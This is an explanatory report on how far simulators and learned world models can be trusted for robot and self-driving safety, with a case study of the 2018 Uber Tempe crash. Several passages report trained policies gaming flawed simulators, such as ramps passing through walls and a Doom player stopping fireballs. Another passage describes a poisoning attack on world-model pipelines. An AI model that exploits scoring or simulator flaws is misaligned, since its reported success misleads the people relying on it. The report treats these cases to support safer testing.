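| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 150% (no use as a limit) | 68% |

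An error this large is possible. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a one in 1,000 chance of falling at each step and can't get up again. Over 1,000 steps it scores 1,000 points in the simulator and an average of 632 in reality, which is about 37 percent lower and matches the figure in the table.

Because such cases exist, nobody can improve the formula without adding conditions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, a 2026 paper on simulator training, concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator. The lemma gives a worst case, and developers can't use it as a forecast, because in many real tasks a robot that slips can often recover.

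The condition on p is also hard to check. It has to hold in every state, but developers can measure the error only where they have real data.

### Why training makes the errors worse

The lemma compares the simulator with reality for one fixed policy, but training tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, which favours policies that the simulator overrates.

Suppose a robot could pick up a parcel in 100 ways, each of which works 70 percent of the time in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate of half of them by ten percentage points and underestimates the rest by ten. Its average error is zero, so a developer who checks only the average will find nothing wrong. But training will select one of the overestimated ways, and the robot will succeed 70 percent of the time instead of the 80 percent predicted in simulation.

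Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the error in the lemma, because the simulator may overestimate the policy that training selects and underestimate a better one. Even this bound assumes that p holds everywhere. A learned model is most reliable near its training data, but optimising the policy can lead it away from that data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, with an added term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

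Dharna and colleagues recount a well-documented case of policies exploiting physics errors in a game of hide-and-seek. Researchers trained two teams of simulated players in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, with boxes, ramps and walls that the players could move. The seekers learned to climb over walls with the ramps. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let players push themselves along without touching the ground. Both exploits depended on the simulator's physics and would be useless on a real floor.

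The same thing happens in simulations that are learned from data. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a player entirely inside a world model of the video game *Doom*. The player learned to score highly by moving in a way that stopped the model's monsters from shooting fireballs, but this trick doesn't work in the real game.

Both examples are from games, but the problem also occurs in engineering today. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, a 2026 paper on solar panel design, an AI-guided search first got extremely high scores with panels whose layers floated in the air. The researchers had to keep correcting the scoring and the simulator. For robots, *WoVR* (2026) warns that a world model's errors accumulate as the policy acts in it and that the policy can exploit them. *HaWMPO* (2026) proposes using a second model to estimate how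 reliable each imagined attempt is and giving less reliable attempts less weight in training. This can help only with errors that the second model detects.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) provides direct evidence that such errors reach a real robot. The researchers trained one policy in a world model and another in a repaired version that better matched actions to their consequences. They gave each policy 50 real trials in each of four scenes, using the same object placements for both and not telling the operator which policy was running. The policy from the original model succeeded in 46 percent of trials, and the policy from the repaired model in 76.5 percent. The gap was widest in a two-step task with a cup and a banana, where the success rates were 14 and 62 percent. The trials measured whether the robot completed its task, not how often a world model's errors make a robot dangerous.

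### System identification and domain randomisation

Developers have two standard ways to make a policy less dependent on a simulator's mistakes. In system identification, they measure the real machine and use the measurements to correct the simulator. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulator during training so that the policy has to work under many conditions.

*AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes system identification for a robot arm and hand:

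1. The engineers send each joint smooth back-and-forth commands and record how it moves.
2. They replay the same commands in the simulator.
3. For each joint, they adjust the simulated stiffness and damping until the simulated movement matches the recording as closely as possible.

This corrects only quantities that the simulator already contains. If the equations for a motor leave out some effect, no stiffness value will make up for it. He and Xu consider such structural errors the hardest to fix. In a 2019 experiment, researchers replaced a simulator's motor equations with a learned network. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, without further training, and the robot could get up after a fall.

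Domain randomisation also follows a few steps:

1. The developer lists the properties that might differ in reality, such as lighting, friction, mass and delay.
2. The developer chooses a range for each.
3. Before each simulated attempt, the simulator draws new values from those ranges.
4. Training looks for the policy with the best average score across all the draws.
5. The developer tries the policy on the real machine.

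In symbols, developers train the policy π to maximise E[J(π, ξ)], where ξ is one draw of the simulator's settings, J is the policy's score under those settings, and E is the average over all draws. Some developers optimise for the worst draws instead. This makes the machine more cautious, which is useful when a failure would be serious, but can reduce its performance.

Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual version in 2017. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In 2018 another team varied mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and the resulting policy could control a real robot to push objects without further training.

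Also in 2018, a third team found that randomising the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. *AdaDexTrack* follows the same order and randomises the objects the hand manipulates over wider ranges.

More recent experiments show how much of a gap can remain. SplatSim, a 2025 system that He and Xu review, replaces a simulator's graphics with 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained on its images succeeded in 86.25 percent of real attempts on average, compared with 97.5 percent for policies trained on real data. Better images also do not correct errors in contact forces. Another option is to mix simulated training data with real demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which this raised average success from 45 to 83 percent across six real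 tasks, on a robot arm and a humanoid.

These results come mostly from single teams. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer from simulation to reality. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated the effect of what the researchers had transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition. They left out self-driving cars, so their findings about robots may not apply to vehicles.

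### A factor that nobody varied

Randomisation covers only the properties on the developer's list. Suppose the developer of the warehouse robot varies friction between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes the wet floor, but gives the whole floor the same friction in each simulated attempt. In the real warehouse, a puddle lies under only the robot's left wheels. When the robot brakes, the right wheels grip better and it swings to the right, perhaps into a shelf or a person.

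More simulated attempts wouldn't help, because none of them contains a half-wet floor. A wider range of friction wouldn't help either, though it might make the robot slower everywhere. The developer has to think of varying friction from wheel to wheel. An assumption register should therefore list what the developer held constant as well as what they varied and over what range.

Setting the ranges automatically doesn't solve this. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using a method that widens the ranges as the policy improves. As *Physical AI* points out, the method still adjusts only the parameters that somebody selected.

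A 2018 experiment with cloth shows the limits of randomising a simulation. Researchers randomised both the images and the physics to train a robot arm to handle fabric. On the real arm, the policy succeeded about 90 percent of the time at the easiest task, but only about 40 percent at diagonal folding and 47 percent at hanging the cloth up. In He and Xu's interpretation, the policy had learned to see the cloth and make roughly the right movement, but had not learned how the material behaves.

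### One world model behind many machines

If several developers train in the same world model, their machines can all end up with the same error. Testing may not reveal it, because one false assumption in a shared world model can defeat several protections at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous behaviour one time in 10. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only one time in 100. But if both tests run in a world model where cars hardly ever skid, both will miss the skidding, and so would a third test in the same model.

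A public agency that buys a self-driving shuttle may repeat the manufacturer's mistakes if it tests the shuttle in the manufacturer's own simulator. Zhang and colleagues point out that this simulator is often the most useful one, since it depends on confidential details of the vehicle. Stanford Law School argues that whoever deploys a system trained or tested in a learned environment must first establish that the environment is valid for that use.

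Someone could also plant an error on purpose by altering training data so that a model learns something false, which is called data poisoning. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) reports that poisoned driving data can look realistic and still bias a model's predictions. If developers then use the model to generate training examples or safety tests, the error spreads to other systems.

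*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates such an attack from start to finish. The original recordings looked safe. Dangerous examples appeared only in the data that a world model generated from them, and a policy trained on that data became unsafe. For vision-language-action models, the paper presents only a proof of concept. Still, a developer who finds nothing wrong in the original recordings also needs to check the data the world model generates from them.

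## How can a developer show that a simulated result holds in reality?

A developer can run the same trials in the simulator and on the real machine and measure how far the results differ. This can expose errors that the developer would miss by reading the simulator's code or watching its videos. The result of the comparison holds only for a particular use. A simulator that predicts very well how often a warehouse robot delivers its boxes may still predict very badly how close the robot comes to people.

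### Matched trials

Suppose the developer wants to use the simulator to estimate how often the robot stops less than 10 centimetres from a person. The comparison could go like this:

1. The developer writes down the use and its conditions, such as speeds up to 2 metres per second on dry or wet floors.
2. They choose the quantities that matter for safety. Here these are the gap left after each stop, and the delay and braking distance that explain it.
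3. They draw test conditions at random from those the robot will meet in the warehouse, before looking at any simulated results.
4. They run each condition twice, once with the real robot and a moving dummy and once in the simulator, with the same software, load and starting positions.
5. They compare the results trial by trial, and separately for dry and wet floors.
6. They record where the simulator stops being reliable. If its gaps are within 3 centimetres of the real ones on dry floors but 20 centimetres off on wet ones, the assumption register restricts it to dry floors.

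Some disagreement between simulated and real results is due to chance, because two real runs from the same starting position also differ. A developer can measure this variation by repeating some of the real trials. A developer can also make a poor simulator look good by choosing easy test conditions. In the HAI brief, Zhang and colleagues want independent evaluators to define the test conditions as well as run the tests.

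The developer also has to choose how to compare the simulator with the real robot. They can replay the real robot's recorded actions in the simulator, which tests whether the same actions have the same effects. Or they can let the policy react to the simulated images, so one wrong image can change every later action. The second test is harder and closer to how developers use a simulator.

When simulated and real results disagree, it helps to replace one simulated part at a time with its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and Flores Valdez (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small vehicle in four set-ups that ranged from software alone to fully real driving. If a result changes only when a real camera replaces the simulated one, the simulated images are the likely cause. For example, in *Cam2Sim* (2026), driving software never completed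 a scenario in an ordinary simulator, but completed every run once the researchers made the simulated images more realistic. Its path was then also closer to the real vehicle's. These results are preliminary, but they show that a simulator can underestimate a system's performance as well as overestimate it.

### Why correlation is not enough

Many studies summarise the comparison with a correlation. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 when the simulated and real results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 when they have no linear relationship. Take three invented policies:

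| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated failure | Real failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 97% | 80% | 3% | 20% |
| C | 95% | 70% | 5% | 30% |

The correlation is 1 because real success is always five times simulated success minus 405 percentage points. Yet the simulator understates the failures of policy C by a factor of six and those of policy A by a factor of ten. Simulated success differs from real success by an average of 17 percentage points (the average absolute error). A developer could safely use this simulator to pick the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether that policy is good enough to release.

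Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, explain why a simulator can rank policies correctly even when its scores for them are wrong. The error in a comparison between two policies is the difference between the simulator's errors for each. If it scores both policies 20 points too high, the errors cancel and the ranking is right. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, running and walking. A world model ranked the policies well, scoring 0.96 for running and 0.80 for walking on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

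A ranking that is good overall can still put the wrong policy first. On the walking task, the loss from choosing the model's top-ranked policy grew by about three quarters when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32, because picking the top score from a larger pool is more likely to select an overrated policy, just as training tends to do. On the running task, a larger pool did not increase the loss.

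*PrimeSim* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator, using eight policies that succeeded between 29 and 85 percent of the time. One world model reached a correlation of 0.91, but it underestimated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points, and a developer would be choosing between those three. A high correlation is also easier to get when policies vary so widely in ability. Before a release, the candidates may all succeed more than 95 percent of the time, and a correlation measured across good and bad policies is little help in distinguishing them.

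### Correcting a simulated score with real trials

A few real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 matched trials, it succeeds 94 times in the simulator and 82 times in reality. The simulator was therefore 12 points too optimistic, and the corrected estimate is

95% + (82% − 94%) = 83%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted it to robots. It doesn't require an accurate simulator, but it does need the following:

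- The matched trials are a random sample of the same conditions as the 10,000 runs. If all 100 took place on dry floors, the correction misses any error on wet ones.
- The trials are independent of each other.
- Those conditions represent the ones in which people will use the robot.
- The policy and the definition of success are the same throughout, so an updated policy needs new matched trials.

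The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 100 matched trials. An approximate 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N)

where n is the number of matched trials, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the real and simulated result in each of them, N is the number of simulated runs, and v is the standard deviation of their results. With success as 1 and failure as 0, the margin depends on whether the simulator fails in the same trials as the real robot.

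*Illustrative calculation for the example above*

| Evidence | Estimate | Approximate margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 real trials alone | 82% | ±7.5 points |
| Corrected estimate, if all 6 simulated failures also fail in reality | 83% | ±6.4 points |
| Corrected estimate, if none of the 6 do | 83% | ±9.3 points |

In the good case, the developer would need about 139 real trials to get the same precision without a simulator, so the simulator reduces the number of real trials needed by 28 percent. In the bad case, the developer would be better off ignoring the simulator. Running a million simulated trials instead of 10,000 would barely change either margin.

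Badithela and colleagues found savings of 20 to 25 percent on real robot arms, using stricter intervals that remain valid for small samples. They tested one policy trained for a single task and another trained for several, varying the objects and starting positions. They also describe a case where the simulator was too far from reality to help. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that extra simulated runs add no precision when the simulator is a weak predictor of real outcomes.

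Matching may help even less when developers compare two policies. Ariq and Ahmad started both policies in each pair from the same position, hoping the model would make similar errors for both. The correlation between the errors was only 0.007 on the running task and 0.090 on the walking task, probably because different policies soon take different paths. With eight matched trials per comparison, their method could certify a winner in 13 percent of decisions on one task and in none on the other. Their "real" trials ran in a conventional simulator, so the figures may differ on physical robots.

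### Rare failures and the rule of three

A robot that completes 300 trials without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, the limit is about 1 percent, because a robot that fails on average once in 100 trials would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

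One percent is a high rate for a dangerous failure in a robot that makes thousands of movements a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. At one trial every five minutes, day and night, this would take more than 28 years. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The trials have to be independent and representative, as before. Three hundred stops on the same dry floor are good evidence about that floor but little evidence about the rest of the warehouse.

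Simulated runs don't always fill the gap. Suppose the robot has no failures in 10,000 simulated runs, and none in 100 matched trials either in the simulator or in reality. The correction is zero. The formula above also gives a margin of zero, but it doesn't work when every result is the same. By the rule of three, the simulator and reality could still disagree in up to 3 percent of trials, so the developer is left with the same 3 percent limit that the 100 real trials would have given on their own.

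A small amount of physical testing can't rule out rare harms, however good the simulated results are. A developer can make a stronger case by limiting the robot's speed and force, so that a failure does less damage, and by testing the conditions most likely to cause failures. Zhang and colleagues add that monitoring and incident reporting have to continue after release, because even strong tests will miss some rare conditions.

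### What recent experiments found

Three experiments show how much the result depends on what researchers measure. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics simulator with a real robot arm. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested a world model built on the company's video generator Veo. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replayed recorded robot actions in another world model.

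| Experiment | Design | Correlation with reality | Absolute error | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | 3 policies, 2 tasks, 360 simulated and 360 real runs | 0.91 for task success, 0.09 for safety violations | 10 points for task success, 28 for violations | Violation rates |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 policies, 5 tasks, more than 1,600 real trials | 0.86 for one policy across changed scenes | Predicted success too low | Examples only |
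| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 matched sessions each | 0.98 for task success | No average error in the main results | Not included |

The absolute errors for *ManiGuard* are averages calculated from its published counts.

The *ManiGuard* experiment is the most useful of the three for safety. Its two tasks were picking an object out of clutter and opening a drawer. The researchers ran each policy 30 times per task in the original scene and 30 times in scenes with the objects moved or the target's appearance changed. They did the same in the simulator. A run could complete its task and still count as unsafe, for instance if the robot knocked something over.

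In the changed clutter scenes, none of the 90 simulated runs broke a safety rule, but 53 of the 90 real runs did. A developer who applied the rule of three to the simulated runs would have put the violation rate below about 3.3 percent, but the rate in the real runs was 59 percent. The developer could not have spotted this problem from task success alone. The best policy finished the task in 27 of its 30 real runs, compared with 18 in the simulator, but 14 of those 27 successes were unsafe.

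Some of the disagreement may come from the experiment itself. Peng and colleagues matched the physical scenes only approximately and used only one physical set-up per task. A program checked the safety rules in the simulator, while a human operator judged the real runs. Even so, the experiment gives a strong reason not to assume that a simulator that predicts success also predicts harm. The simulator still helped find kinds of unsafe behaviour. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in the simulator and on the real arm.

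The Google DeepMind team used its world model for the same purpose. The researchers edited images of real scenes to add hazards, then let the policy act in the generated video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This is a good way to find dangers without putting anyone at risk, but the report gives no count of the hazards the world model missed or falsely predicted, so it can't support a claim about how often the robot is unsafe. The episodes also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

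High correlations between simulated and real task success are now common. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between a world model and a real-robot leaderboard across eight policies, which reacted to the images the model generated. Predicted levels of success can still be too low or too high. The Veo model's predictions were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found scores slightly above the real ones, using 20 starting positions for each of four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces some overestimates to world models showing failed grasps as completed. Its own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator.

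*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared real runs of a test car with 98 simulated ones to find out which measurements carry over to reality. The car rotated by the same amount as in the simulator, but the comparison revealed a defect that neither set of data showed alone. For safety, the researchers drove the real car at about 6 metres per second, and only where the simulator predicted that it could complete the manoeuvre. The comparison therefore can't show whether the simulator correctly predicts where the danger begins.

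### Benchmarks of world models

A shared benchmark could save each developer some of this work. But when the HAI brief appeared in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues found none adequate for safety-critical use. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, VBench measures the visual quality of generated video, VideoPhy tests whether the video follows everyday physics, and WorldArena tests whether a world model is useful for training and testing robots. A model can score highly on such tests and still be weak in physical reasoning or perform poorly when conditions change.

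Newer work clarifies the problem but does not solve it. *GigaWorld-1* (July 2026) argues that a world model used for testing should reproduce a policy's risks, in addition to its success rate and ranking. The paper's central measure is still agreement between the model's results and real outcomes, assessed mainly by correlation.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether robot policies fail in world models the same way they fail in a reference environment. It ran the same policies in seven world models and in the reference environment, then compared what kind of mistake the robot made, at which stage of the task, and which small changes to the scene turned success into failure. The main results use a conventional simulator as the reference, though the benchmark also includes 400 runs on a real humanoid robot.

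The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference simulator's, but its correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.05. Two runs of the reference simulator agreed at 0.94 and 0.90, so chance explains little of the model's disagreement with the reference. In one task, a policy failed to grasp a small block in 66 percent of reference runs and failed while placing it in 16 percent. One world model predicted 6 and 46 percent, which would lead a developer to work on placing when the policy fails mostly at grasping.

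The results for changed scenes matter most for setting operating limits. When the researchers turned a bottle another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, 95 percent of the models' predictions understated the effect, so a developer who relied on them would set the limits too wide.

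*WorldFailBench* comes closer than earlier benchmarks to providing the evidence needed for a safety decision, but it doesn't overturn the HAI finding. It covers a limited set of robot tasks, measures task failures rather than injuries or damage, and sets no threshold for acceptable use. *ManiGuard* does measure safety violations, but it tests policies, and its simulated violation rates did not predict the real ones. Until better methods exist, Zhang and colleagues want existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests.

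### What the UN driving rules ask of a simulator

Regulators have gone further with vehicles. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving, a global technical regulation now numbered 26 and UN Regulation 185. The rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Manufacturers must also support their safety claims with track tests and real-world trials as well as simulation.

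According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment prepared for the June session requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the software around it. For the wet-road car, the manufacturer would have to state whether the simulator covers wet asphalt and how far anyone has checked its simulation of tyre grip. A European Commission proposal from April would allow the assessors who confirm the manufacturer's results to use virtual tests, but these should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

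An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, available through EUR-Lex, already has an annex on judging the credibility of virtual tests. The new rules apply the same idea to vehicles that drive themselves. According to a Japanese representative whose remarks GlobalAutoRegs records, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed pass marks. This lets the rules cover different kinds of vehicle, but a manufacturer and an assessor may disagree about how close a simulator has to be to reality.

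Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted in late January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month. A guidance document from November explains how to apply both sets of rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists further work on credibility and testing for the next phase.

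Officials are also discussing whether manufacturers could replace some physical tests with virtual ones under other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a November workshop left several questions open, including how to define levels of credibility and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins. If a simulator's results are 12 points too optimistic, give or take 6, the rules would have to specify how much of that range a manufacturer must allow for.

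## What new dangers appear when a model is joined to a machine?

Even good evidence that a simulator matches one robot applies only to that robot. An integrator who puts the same model on another arm, with another gripper and camera, changes what the model's outputs do.

Take an invented warehouse arm that picks boxes off a moving conveyor. The model sends a command that worked in the laboratory: reach forward 30 centimetres and close the gripper. Any of these differences could spoil it:

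- The camera sits one degree off its intended angle, so a box 2 metres away is 3.5 centimetres from where the model places it.
- The image is 0.2 seconds old. On a conveyor moving at 0.5 metres per second, the box has travelled 10 centimetres since.
- The new gripper is 10 centimetres longer, and its fingertips go 10 centimetres too far.
- The box is heavier, so the arm swings further before it settles.
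- The brakes deliver half the force, which doubles the distance the arm needs to stop.
- The controller smooths out sharp turns, and the arm cuts a corner through space that the model meant to avoid.
- A shelf post stands where the laboratory had empty floor, and the arm can trap a worker's hand against it.

The model and its test scores are the same in every case. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler mismatch, in which a model trained on simulated high-definition images will fail if the robot's camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. The white paper summarises a panel of automotive and robotics specialists, who judged from experience, not from a count, that many deployment problems arise where disciplines meet rather than within a single discipline.

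### Parts that work alone and fail together

Suppose the gripper's maker designs it to open when the power fails, so that it can't trap someone's hand. The arm's maker designs the emergency stop to cut the power to everything on the arm. Both choices are sensible, and both products pass their tests. But once the integrator joins them, pressing the emergency stop while the gripper is holding a 10-kilogram box drops the box on anyone underneath.

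Incompatible assumptions of this kind are one reason verified components can add up to an unsafe machine, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*. Another is common-cause failure, such as when a part and its backup both fail because they share a power supply. In an example from Stanford Law School, a safety layer checks the model's proposed action using the same camera as the model. If a pallet blocks the camera's view, the safety layer approves the model's mistaken action.

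### The integration review

An integration review is a series of checks on the combined model and machine before they enter service. Integrators order these checks differently, but a sensible sequence starts with easy checks on paper and ends with tests near real workers.

The integrator first writes an interface contract for each connection between components. The table shows four entries each contract needs, with invented values for the conveyor arm.

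| Entry | Example | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | All distances are in metres | The planner sends 300, meaning millimetres, and the controller reads 300 metres |
| Reference frame | Positions count from the arm's base | The planner sends a position relative to the camera, and the arm reaches to the wrong place |
| Maximum data age | The controller rejects positions from images older than 0.1 seconds | The arm reaches for where the box used to be |
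| Command lifetime | A speed command expires after 0.1 seconds | The planner crashes and the arm keeps moving at the last speed it received |

At 1 metre per second, that command lifetime limits the arm to 10 centimetres of unsupervised movement before it starts to brake.

Two components can keep to their contract and still be dangerous, as the arm and gripper are when the box falls. The next step is therefore a hazard analysis with STPA, Leveson's method. The analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent. They then draw the control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous:

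1. to give it
2. not to give it
3. to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
4. to end it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, the analysts work out how each dangerous case could happen. For the command "cut the power", the first question leads them to the falling box. Because the diagram includes people, they also have to ask how a supervisor would know when to press the button.

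STPA finds only the dangers that analysts think of. In software-in-the-loop testing, the integrator runs the robot's real software against a simulated arm, thousands of times if necessary. This can reveal interactions that nobody imagined, such as a planner and a collision-avoidance program that keep reversing each other's commands until the arm shakes.

So far, the software has run on an office computer. For hardware-in-the-loop testing, the integrator connects the robot's own computer and controllers to the simulator, which supplies the sensor signals and receives the motor commands. This shows how fast the software runs on the robot's hardware. A model that takes 0.05 seconds to run on the developer's workstation may take 0.25 seconds on the robot's smaller computer, exceeding the contract's limit on data age.

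In ordinary runs the cables stay connected and the sensors keep working, so the integrator next causes faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. They might delay messages, unplug a sensor, restart the computer in the middle of a movement or freeze the camera image. The frozen image is an especially good test because it looks normal. The age limit should catch it, but won't if the camera's software keeps giving the old image a new timestamp.

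All of these tests inherit the simulator's errors. Controlled physical trials add real friction, glare and bending metal, at low speed and with dummies in place of people. They might show that a heavy box makes the arm vibrate enough to blur the camera's images. A pilot then puts the robot in the real workplace, with limits on its area, speed, hours and tasks. The pilot adds workers who have never seen the test plan. One of them may reach past a scanner to free a stuck box because restarting the robot properly takes too long.

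Finally, a named person approves or refuses the machine. Stanford Law School says the organisation should decide who this person is, what evidence they need and who can stop a deployment. The approver can spot a pattern that separate test teams miss. Each team may have accepted a remaining risk because the emergency stop would deal with it, so that all these risks depend on the same button.

### The crash in Tempe

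On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events from the car's data.

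| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What the system predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her about 107 metres ahead, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Predicted either no movement or travel along the next lane |
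| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted no movement, then travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found that steering around her was no longer possible, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | The safety driver turned the wheel |
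| 0 | | The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors on Uber's car had the woman in view for more than five seconds, but the software never identified that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane.

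People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the block. The company trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies as jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The training staff could have corrected the software's assumption about where pedestrians cross.

Uber's engineers deliberately added a pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would slow gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

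Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, but the software capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Starting from no braking, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, but the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the pause alone would therefore have helped only partly.

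The XC90 left the factory with a system that warns the driver and brakes for pedestrians. This system switched off whenever Uber's was driving, and both companies gave the same two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially.

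The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight of drivers among the contributing factors.

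The inattention was foreseeable, because research in many industries has found that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Yet Uber had cut its crew from two people per car to one about five months earlier. Supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings from the cars' driver-facing cameras, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule.

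### Which steps could have caught the failures

| Failure in Tempe | Step that could have caught it |
| --- | --- |
| The software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Hazard analysis that included the safety drivers, or a track trial of the software with the training dummies |
| Each new classification erased the woman's earlier positions | Interface contract between detection and prediction, then software-in-the-loop runs in which an object's label keeps changing |
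| The car braked too late and too weakly | STPA, applied to the "brake" command |
| Two braking systems could not work together | Interface contract for radar frequencies and braking priority, then hardware-in-the-loop tests with both systems sending commands |
| The driver was not watching | STPA with the driver in the control loop, then a pilot in which supervisors review the cabin video |
| Every other gap relied on the driver | The named approver |

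This matching is easy in hindsight, and the NTSB did not test whether such a review would have worked. The changes Uber made before it resumed public testing in December 2018 are better evidence that the problems could be solved. Its engineers moved their radars to other frequencies and agreed with Volvo on a rule for braking priority. They added jaywalking to the software, kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second pause. Uber's own simulation showed that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the collision. Uber also went back to two people per car, installed a camera that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds, and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

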